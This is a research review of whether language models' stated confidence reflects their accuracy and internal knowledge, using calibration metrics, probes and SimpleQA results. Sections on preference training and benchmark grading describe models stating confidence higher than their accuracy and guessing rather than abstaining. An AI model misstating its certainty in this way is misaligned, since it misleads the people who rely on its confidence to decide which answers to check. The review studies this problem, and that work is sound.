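# Whether language models' stated uncertainty reflects what they know: factual recall, hidden knowledge and ensembling

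## What do "stated uncertainty" and "internal knowledge" mean, and how is each measured?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, until it predicts a very large collection of text well. The parameters come to hold a great deal of factual information, but the model still answers some factual questions wrongly. Its *stated uncertainty* is the probability (such as 80%) or grade (such as "likely") that it writes when someone asks how sure it is. *Internal knowledge* is a looser term for, roughly, the facts that the parameters hold, whether or not those facts appear in an answer. Researchers can observe it only through measurements, each of which assumes some view of what it means to know a fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) proposed their own definition in *Inside-Out* because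 they found no well-defined one in the literature.

People who rely on a model's answers can rarely check them all, and often have only its stated confidence to help them decide which ones to check. If that confidence is a poor guide but the model holds better information internally, better measurements could catch errors and better prompts might recover correct answers.

The concern here is knowledge that a model fails to express. A model can also express less than it knows because it was trained to keep a secret, but findings about ordinary recall do not necessarily apply to that case.

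### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) divides the production of a token into four stages. First, the system encodes the input text as numbers. The network's layers then turn those numbers into successive internal representations, called activations. Next, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Finally, a selection rule picks one token. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. On a closed-book question, the model must answer using only the question and its parameters, without search or supplied documents.

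One question can yield several answers because of the rule used to select each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives one fixed answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature adjusts. If the network gives token *i* the raw score zᵢ, sampling at temperature T picks it with probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). At T = 1 the draw follows the model's own distribution, and lower values concentrate it on the most probable tokens.

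Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model assigned a probability of 0.761 to "BMW" and 0.012 to "Volvo". Because sampling is random, the same model given the same question at temperature 1 should answer "BMW" about three times in four and "Volvo" about once in eighty tries.

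### Five readings of confidence

*Stated confidence* can be measured through a text interface alone. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a prompt that asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. A prompt can also use verbal grades. The one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten grades, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). The weakness of this measure is that the model generates its report in the same way as any other text, so the report may reflect learned habits of phrasing. The reported confidence also changes with the wording of the request. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, took fixed answers to 99 trivia questions from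 two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for confidence again in equivalent wordings. Rewording alone moved the stated confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

*Token probability* is measured before a token is selected. The probability of a whole answer a = (a₁, …, aₙ) to a question q is the product of its token probabilities, P(a|q) = Πᵢ P(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁). Every extra token shrinks the product, so researchers often take its n-th root, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, to avoid penalising longer answers. This requires the model's weights or a provider that returns the probabilities, and providers do not always return them. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, they are unavailable for reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they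 answer. A poster in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, obtained them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off.

Even when token probabilities are available, a low one is ambiguous. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a spread of probability there points to missing knowledge. "Vänern is" has many good continuations, so even a model with complete knowledge of the lake would spread probability across them. Short factual answers have a milder form of this problem, since probability is split between variants such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

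An answer's token probability also depends heavily on the text before it. Kim and Kang measured this probability twice for each answer, first after the bare question and then after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Across five open models and four datasets, the average score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. A token probability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the context in which it was measured.

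*P(True)* avoids splitting probability between different wordings of an answer, because the model gives its verdict in a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability of the "True" option. The method requires token probabilities and a second pass through the model. It scores only the answers it is given, so a high score for one does not rule out an equally high score for another. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models tend to rate their own samples as plausible, and that scores cluster around 50% when the prompt has no worked examples. Meyer and colleagues used the name more loosely. Without token probabilities, they asked the model to write down a P(True) in a follow-up call, which this report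 counts as stated confidence.

*Answer frequency* uses only the model's text output. One method is to sample n answers and divide the count of the most common one by n, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) writes as f\*/n. Other studies start from a particular answer and count how many fresh samples match it. Both methods require n calls and a rule for deciding that "NYC" and "New York City" are the same answer. The score is coarse when n is small (three comparison samples allow only four values). It also depends on temperature, which users cannot always set. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, for example, lists temperature among the settings that the model no longer supports. A more basic problem is that frequency measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score for it. In the trivia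 study, all three additional samples matched the original answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes the model's vector of activations h and outputs σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights w and the offset b on questions whose answers they have already marked right or wrong. Gekhman and colleagues, for instance, fed the model a question with a candidate answer, recorded the activations, fitted a separate probe for each layer, and kept the one that did best on a development set. Probing requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. It also requires labelled data, and a probe trained on those labels may extract information that the model doesn't use when it writes an answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues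 (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, treat the reliability of such internal methods as an open question and rely on behaviour alone.

### Calibration and discrimination

Each of these scores can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. A score is *calibrated* if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these, weighting each bin by its number of answers. *Discrimination* is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen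 wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and a lower value means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

Suppose a model answers five questions and gets the first three right.

| Answer | Correct? | Stated confidence | Answer frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 3 | yes | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 4 | no | 0.95 | 0.6 |
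| 5 | no | 0.95 | 0.3 |

Accuracy is 0.60 and stated confidence averages 0.95, so the calibration gap is 0.35. Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Stated confidence is tied in all six, so its AUROC is 0.5 and it does not help in choosing which answer to check. The answer frequencies average 0.62, close to the accuracy of 0.60, and the correct answer has the higher frequency in five of the six pairs. The exception is the pair of answer 3, which is correct at 0.5, and answer 4, which is wrong at 0.6. The AUROC for answer frequency is therefore 5/6, or 0.83.

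The match between 0.62 and 0.60 may be misleading because it compares only averages, and overconfidence on some answers can offset underconfidence on others. If each of the five frequencies had its own bin, the ECE would be 0.34, hardly better than for the stated figures, because each bin would hold a single answer, which is either right or wrong. Calibration is a property of many answers, so small samples give poor estimates of it.

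Temperature scaling, a standard method, can correct the 0.35 gap. It turns a probability p into log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and turns the result back into a probability, σ(z/T). For p = 0.95, the log-odds are about 2.94, and a T of about 7.3 brings every stated probability down to 0.60. This closes the gap but leaves AUROC at 0.5, because the method applies the same increasing function to every score, which cannot swap the order of two answers or separate two that were tied. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports identical ranking results before and after this step. Better ranking requires new information about individual answers, from a different reading or a combination of readings. Kim and Kang's change of context provided such information and raised the average AUROC of token probability from 0.568 to 0.757.

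Some real models behave much like the invented example. GPT-5-nano, one of the models in *The Score Granularity Gap*, gave nearly constant confidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 answered 89.2% of questions correctly on ARC, a set of school science questions, yet its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509. The one-billion-parameter version had an ECE of 0.687 on the same set. Temperature scaling reduced this only to 0.262, because dividing log-odds by a positive constant cannot move a confidence from above one half to below it, and the model was right far less than half the time. Platt scaling, which fits σ(az + b) and so can shift scores as well as shrink them, reduced the ECE to 0.030.

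A model can also be poorly calibrated and still separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek in the follow-up call how likely its answers were to be true, it was underconfident, with an average reply of 0.776 and an accuracy of 0.909. The AUROC was still 0.920, though this estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only nine errors.

### Doubting an answer, holding the right one, producing it

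Good discrimination across many questions is evidence that a model can tell when it may be wrong, but much weaker evidence that it knows a better answer. Gekhman and colleagues point out that knowing an answer is wrong does not guarantee knowing the right one. A model could discriminate well merely by recognizing which kinds of question are hard. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility about the classifiers they trained to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly.

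Testing whether a model holds the right answer requires a different comparison, between candidate answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when scores computed from its activations rank those candidates better than any score computed from its output probabilities. Calderon and colleagues instead test whether the model can reproduce a fact in a context resembling its training text, and call the fact encoded if it can. Researchers test separately whether the model produces the answer, by asking it ordinary questions and grading its replies.

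The Volvo question, which Gekhman and colleagues chose as an illustration, shows that measures of what a model produces, whether it doubts its answer, and whether it holds the right answer can disagree. The model mostly answers "BMW". In 1,000 samples it never produced the full answer "Volvo Buses", although it did produce the shorter "Volvo", which they also counted as correct. P(True) for "BMW" is 0.941, which indicates almost no doubt, while the probe gives it only 0.024. P(True) doesn't distinguish "Volvo Buses" from the wrong "BMW Group", scoring both 0.980. The probe ranks both correct candidates above all four wrong ones, so by that test the model does hold the answer. But the probe's score for "Volvo Buses" is only 0.465, slightly under even odds, so the case that the model knows who makes the bus depends on the order of the candidates.

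## How well does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy on facts?

Language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, and the gap tends to be widest on hard questions. Most of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, from models that newer ones have since replaced. Results from 2026 are mixed, and the clearest concern small models. The earliest finding, from 2022, was more encouraging, but it concerned token probabilities rather than confidence stated in words.

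### Before and after post-training

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest model assigned to the letters were well calibrated across many subjects, and calibration generally improved with model size. But accuracy and calibration both fell sharply when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely.

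They then used P(True) to have each model judge its own answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming questions. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. On short-answer tasks, the judgements improved when the prompt also listed five answers the model had sampled for the same question. They also fine-tuned the model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, without showing it an answer. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new questions from TriviaQA, the trivia dataset used for the fine-tuning, but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. They had first tried having the model write the prediction as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and switched to a numerical output added to the network.

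Most people use a model only after post-training, which is further training on example conversations and on judgements of the model's replies. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) used part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test spanning 57 subjects, to compare GPT-4 before and after post-training. Before post-training, the probability GPT-4 gave to an option generally matched the chance that the option was right, but this calibration was significantly worse afterwards.

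Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing in a model that Anthropic trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies of the kind people prefer. A temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the model's calibration on three different tests. When there are two options, this lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.76. The training had apparently made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them, though the researchers warned that more intensive training might cause damage that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

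### Asking for a number

Many chat models did not expose token probabilities, so it became more important to know whether they could report their confidence in words. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five such models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions. For comparison, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the frequency of the most common one as a measure of confidence. GPT-4's calibration errors were as follows.

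| Question set | Answer frequency | Stated, one guess | Stated, best of four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

For the last column, GPT-4 listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers scored the guess it rated highest. Having to consider alternatives reduced the error considerably on the two sets where it had been large. Stated confidence did not win everywhere: with one guess on SciQ, Claude 2 had an error of 0.204, against 0.181 for its answer frequency. (Tian and colleagues describe their error as an average "(squared)" difference, so it is safest to compare these figures only with each other.)

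The gain was mostly in calibration. The researchers also tested whether confidence helps a user choose which answers to keep. They plotted accuracy against the share of questions answered, keeping the most confident answers first, and measured the area under the curve. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 scored 0.937 with stated confidence and 0.950 with answer frequency, so stated confidence was no better for choosing answers, even though it was better calibrated. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence did help, scoring 0.622 against 0.462 for answer frequency.

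Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight datasets, mostly reasoning tasks such as arithmetic and commonsense questions, with some law and ethics. Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. Average calibration error fell from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4, but AUROC rose only from 0.513 to 0.627, which is still poor.

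One of their results shows how a low calibration error can mislead. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, solved 93.6% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was therefore only 0.064, although its confidence couldn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. When confidence stays within a narrow, high range, calibration error mostly measures how hard the questions are. A model that always states 90% confidence has an error of 0.05 on questions it gets right 85% of the time, and 0.50 on questions it gets right 40% of the time. This probably explains part of the difference between GPT-4's good result on TriviaQA and its bad one on TruthfulQA.

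### SimpleQA

Factual questions that models often get wrong are therefore a more demanding test. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 such questions published by OpenAI. Each question has a single short answer that should not change over time, such as the winner of an engineering award in 2010. Two people had to reach the same answer independently, but the researchers estimate that about 3% of the questions or reference answers are still faulty. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong.

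Wei and colleagues asked four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini) for their best guess at each answer and their confidence in it as a percentage. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but was well below it, and the gap was larger for the mini models. They then asked every question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was correct. For o1-preview the two were roughly equal.

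Answer frequency thus looked better than stated confidence here, whereas Tian and colleagues had mostly found the opposite. Several differences between the studies could have contributed. Wei and colleagues used much harder questions and drew 100 samples instead of ten. They also counted two answers as the same only if the text matched, while Tian and colleagues used a language model to recognise different wordings of one answer. Exact matching counts each wording separately, which lowers an answer's frequency and could offset some overconfidence.

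OpenAI's choice of questions probably enlarges the gap for its own models. Even a well-calibrated GPT-4 will look overconfident on questions picked because it got them wrong, and closely related models may too, to some extent. But *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) found a similar pattern using the same kind of request on Chinese questions. Every model tested was less accurate than it claimed whenever it stated a confidence above 50. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, calibration improved steadily from 3 billion parameters to 72 billion.

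### Results from 2026

Small models' stated confidence is still a poor guide to whether their answers are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) asked the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 a thousand TriviaQA questions, with a short prompt requesting an answer and a confidence percentage. The model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 43% wrong. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance, while a probe on its activations reached 0.805. Cacioli also reports that in his earlier study, instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

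Mason and Anand report that in four families of open models, wrong answers tended to receive higher stated confidence than right ones. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Their test was unusual because it included questions about things that do not exist, such as a syndrome with an invented name, alongside common facts and true but implausible ones (wombats produce cube-shaped droppings). The models were moderately confident about facts they got right and most confident about the plausible inventions. This is a serious weakness for anyone who might ask about a study that was never published. But the AUROC depends on how many questions about invented things the test contains, so it does not show that wrong answers receive higher confidence on ordinary questions about real people and events.

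Larger current models may behave differently. Meyer and colleagues found that DeepSeek Flash was underconfident, which hints at this, but their sample was small. None of the studies described here tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the leading models of autumn 2026. Calibration improved with size and capability within most of the model families above, which is a reason to expect better calibration from newer models. Those models still need to be measured, especially because developers have also changed how they train them.

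### Confidence as a style of writing

One proposed cause of the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy is that models learn to express confidence from human text, where people often do so to be polite or persuasive. Xiong and colleagues suspect imitation because the percentages models state cluster at high, round numbers, much like the ones people give.

To study what a model learns from text alone, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on classical Chinese, without post-training. They measured its perplexity on descriptions of historical events. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a value of 30 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 30 tokens each time. With 92 prompts of each kind, perplexity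 averaged 31.3 for real events and 74.7 for invented ones, such as a Tang emperor ordering the conquest of the Arab Empire. It was highest, at 132.8, for prompts that attached a fictional act to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying.

Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on old texts expressed doubt more often on familiar kinds of question than on unfamiliar ones. They sampled 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of", which appeared at a rate of 8.3% for familiar kinds of question and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones. They explain that officials in the texts open with "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in confident detail, so the model learned the phrase as part of a familiar exchange. They call this reversal only suggestive because it rests on seven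 snapshots of a single training run. The evidence that hedging did not improve with training is more persuasive. Over those snapshots, on a small set of prompts, the perplexity ratio between invented and real events rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while the rate of hedging showed no upward trend. In comparisons with English and Japanese models, perplexity separated real from invented history in six of eight models, but expressions of doubt did not track what the model knew in any of them.

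It isn't clear that perplexity measures historical knowledge in any strong sense. The phrase for a campaign against the Arabs never occurs in the training corpus, so the model may have assigned it a low probability only because the combination of words was unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues also didn't ask their models for a confidence level. Kadavath and colleagues tested a 52-billion-parameter model that also had no post-training, and its P(True) scores were fairly well calibrated once the prompt contained worked examples. Chen and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that small models do not learn from ordinary text to express doubt unprompted at the right moments. This is narrower than their conclusion that saying "I don't know" requires explicit training.

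### Training on people's preferences

Post-training could teach models to state their confidence accurately, but it could also make them sound too confident. If raters prefer assured replies, training on their choices makes such replies more likely. A 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that preference data is biased against hedged text and that deployed models tend not to express uncertainty even when their answers are wrong.

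*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of this kind of training more cleanly than the GPT-4 result does. It compares the original Mistral 7B, a version fine-tuned on example replies, and a version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The researchers attribute this to the training objective. Unlike DPO, both text prediction and fine-tuning on examples use a "proper" loss, which a model minimises by matching the true probabilities.

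These results concern the probabilities behind a model's answers. Nakkiran and colleagues measured how the answers spread over different meanings, and OpenAI measured the probabilities of letters. A model with distorted probabilities could still state a sensible percentage. Tian and colleagues found several RLHF-trained models whose stated confidence was better calibrated than their answer frequency. Preference training also can't fully explain overconfident words, because Mason and Anand found their inverted pattern in models with and without instruction tuning.

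Mason and Anand also point out that reviewers have limited time to check answers. If a reviewer doesn't have time to check either a true answer about an obscure study or a plausible fabrication, both earn the same reward, and the model cannot learn from that reward to give one and withhold the other. The argument is sound for answers that nobody checks. But Mason and Anand say it applies to supervision of a deployed system, and people who prepare training data can spend longer on each answer.

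### Grading that rewards a guess

The other proposed cause is the way developers score their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average if it always guesses when unsure. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for abstaining, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains made-up information.

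Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing, so it scores better by guessing than by abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, the guess averages 0.2 − 0.8*c* points, and abstaining is better when *c* is above 0.25. A penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes guessing worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above *t*. This penalty is 1 point for *t* = 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. Kalai and colleagues print 2 for *t* = 0.75, which does not fit their formula. They propose adding such penalties to the main benchmarks and stating the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust its behaviour to it.

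SimpleQA counts abstentions separately, so it is possible to work out how penalties would have changed the 2024 ranking. The last three columns below apply a penalty to the percentages that Wei and colleagues published.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 42.7 | −5.4 | −390.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.2 | −22.6 | −509.0 |
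| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 28.9 | −7.2 | −296.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 5.1 | −14.5 | −171.3 |

GPT-4o outscores Claude 3 Haiku by 33 points when errors carry no penalty, but scores lower when an error subtracts as many points as a correct answer adds. With either penalty, a model that refused every question would have beaten all four models. The models were not told about any penalty and might have abstained more if they had been.

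One result in the same table fits poorly with the grading theory. Anthropic and OpenAI faced much the same public benchmarks, yet GPT-4o declined 1% of the questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35%. Grading may create pressure to guess, but developers can evidently resist it. Kalai and colleagues support the theory with a proof about optimal test-taking and the survey of benchmarks. They do not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, which would test the theory directly.

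The incentive also has more effect on whether a model answers than on the confidence it states. SimpleQA grades a hedged answer only on whether it is correct, so a model could write "20%" next to every guess without lowering its score. The incentive explains why models write "95%" instead only if the habit of answering assertively, which grading does encourage, carries over to the percentages. The studies here do not test whether it does.

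## Do a model's internal states predict its errors better than its words do?

A model's internal states usually predict its errors better than its words do, at least in open models of moderate size. In most published comparisons, a probe on the model's activations separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does, as it did for the small Gemma model Cacioli tested. The probe may be detecting whether the model has recalled a fact, but it could also do well just by distinguishing hard questions from easy ones, which would not require access to the activations.

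### How a correctness probe works

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) built probes for four open models (two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) on ten datasets. Later studies mostly follow the same steps.

1. Ask the model a large number of questions and save its replies. Orgad and colleagues used greedy decoding and let the model write as much as it liked.
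2. Compare each reply with a reference answer and label it *z* = 1 if it is right and *z* = 0 if it is wrong. They dropped refusals, which are easy to spot without a probe.
3. Choose a layer and a token, and record the model's activations there as a vector *h* of a few thousand numbers.
4. Fit the probe, p = σ(w·h + b), typically by choosing *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy −Σ[z ln p + (1 − z) ln(1 − p)]. A right answer with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this sum, and a wrong answer with the same score adds 2.30. The model itself does not change.
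5. Repeat this for other layers and tokens, keep the combination that does best on a validation set, and measure its AUROC on questions that played no part in the fitting.

Training on thousands of answers marked right or wrong gives a probe an advantage over stated confidence. The probe can be well calibrated simply because it has learned how often this model is wrong on this kind of question. AUROC is a better test of whether the activations hold extra information, because adjusting confidence for that error rate leaves it unchanged.

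### Where in the answer the signal lies

Earlier probes mostly read the last token of the question or the reply. Orgad and colleagues tried every position from the end of the question to the end of the reply. The signal was strong right after the question, faded as the model wrote, then peaked at what they call the "exact answer tokens", the ones that would change whether the reply is correct if they were altered. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The middle and later layers usually gave the best results. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) later focused its analysis on the same kind of token.

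The AUROC figures for TriviaQA show how much the choice of position matters. A "raw score" here is the number the network gives a token before turning that number into a probability.

| Method | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Lowest raw score in the reply | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Lowest raw score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
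| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised the AUROC by 0.14 for Mistral but by only 0.02 for Llama. Scores based on the output also improved when they covered only the exact answer, so the best probe beat the best of these scores by 0.10 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama. The gap was much wider on some tasks that don't test recall. On Winobias, which tests for gender bias in how a model interprets pronouns, Mistral's best probe reached 0.92, while no output score in the comparison exceeded 0.59. Orgad and colleagues did not ask the models to state their confidence, so their results compare probes only with P(True) and scores computed from the output.

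They also used the probe to choose between answers, sampling 30 replies to each question at temperature 1 and taking the one the probe scored highest. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried, including TriviaQA. Questions that the model mostly got right left little room for improvement. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some cases on questions where the model usually gave one wrong answer but sometimes the right one, or where a right and a wrong answer were about equally common. Part of that gain comes from comparing the probe with taking the most common answer, which always fails on questions selected because their most common answer is wrong. The overall improvement is better evidence that the activations distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

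The probes did not transfer well between datasets. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine, and most results were above chance. But the probes' AUROC was little higher than that of a baseline that needs no training, the lowest raw score in the exact answer. Transfer worked best between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and two other sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models have several separate representations of correctness, each tied to a skill, and no general one. Kadavath and colleagues' trained predictor also transferred poorly. A probe for a medical assistant would therefore need training on labelled medical questions.

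### Probes against stated confidence

Two studies from 2026 directly compare models' internal states with their stated confidence. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, let them answer, and then asked how likely the answer was to be right. Kale also trained probes on five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using the activations at the last token of each request for confidence, the same position from which the model generates its stated figure.

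On three sets of factual questions, including TriviaQA, the best probe applied after the answer had a calibration error 0.17 lower than stated confidence and an AUROC 0.10 higher. The AUROC gain was 0.15 on logical reasoning and 0.07 on mathematics. Before the answer, the open models' stated confidence on factual questions had an average AUROC of 0.61, and the probes improved on it by 0.11. So when a model stated its confidence, its internal states contained some information about whether it would be right that the stated confidence did not reflect.

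Kale then trained a second predictor that uses activations from before the answer to estimate the score a probe would give after it. This achieved much of the calibration improvement that comes from probing after the answer, without having to generate one.

The study also included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but outsiders cannot train probes on them. On factual questions, the confidence they stated before answering also had an average AUROC of 0.61. These much more capable models therefore had just as much room for improvement on this measure, though it is unknown whether a probe would predict their errors better.

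The other comparison concerns forecasts rather than recalled facts. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested two general-purpose models from the GLM family and Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B trained to predict real events from news articles in the prompt. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the eventual answer, and 26% to 33% when they did not.

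| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the dedicated forecaster, the probe was no better than stated confidence at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. The probe was better calibrated, but simpler methods could probably have achieved much of that improvement. The model was right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%, and 44% of the time when it was 75%, so a table of corrections would bring its stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy.

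A test on mathematics problems supports this reading. Sarfati and colleagues took a version of Qwen3 8B trained to state calibrated confidence and corrected its stated values in roughly this way. The corrected values had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe still had a higher AUROC (0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative).

The probe did rank forecasts better than stated confidence for the two GLM models, but the models' reasoning sometimes contained the answer or a probability, which the probe could have picked up. After the researchers removed those cases, the probe's advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash it fell to 0.055, and the interval included zero. The dedicated forecaster's training may explain why its stated confidence ranked forecasts as well as the probe did, but the models differ in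 too many other ways to be sure.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out evidence that affects both its activations and its stated probability. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the forecaster's prompt. In 460 cases, this changed the stated probability by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's score still moved in those 107 cases, and in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time.

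### How stated confidence forms

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) concludes that a model forms its confidence while writing an answer, before any request for a rating, rather than by reading the answer back when asked. The model stores a representation of confidence at the position just after the answer and retrieves it when the request comes. This representation holds substantial information beyond the answer's token probabilities. The researchers compare the process to factual recall, in which early layers gather many attributes of a subject and later layers extract the one needed to answer the question.

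Sarfati and colleagues found a result consistent with this when they made a 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer without reasoning. Its stated confidence was nearly the same as when it reasoned first, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the test questions. The model would mostly have given the same answer and confidence without the reasoning.

These results don't explain why stated confidence tends to be too high. Kale found that probes were best calibrated in the intermediate layers, typically between the 16th and the 24th, and often worse in the last ones. This is consistent with useful information becoming harder to read closer to the output, but finding a mechanism that inflates stated confidence would require changing particular components and observing the effect.

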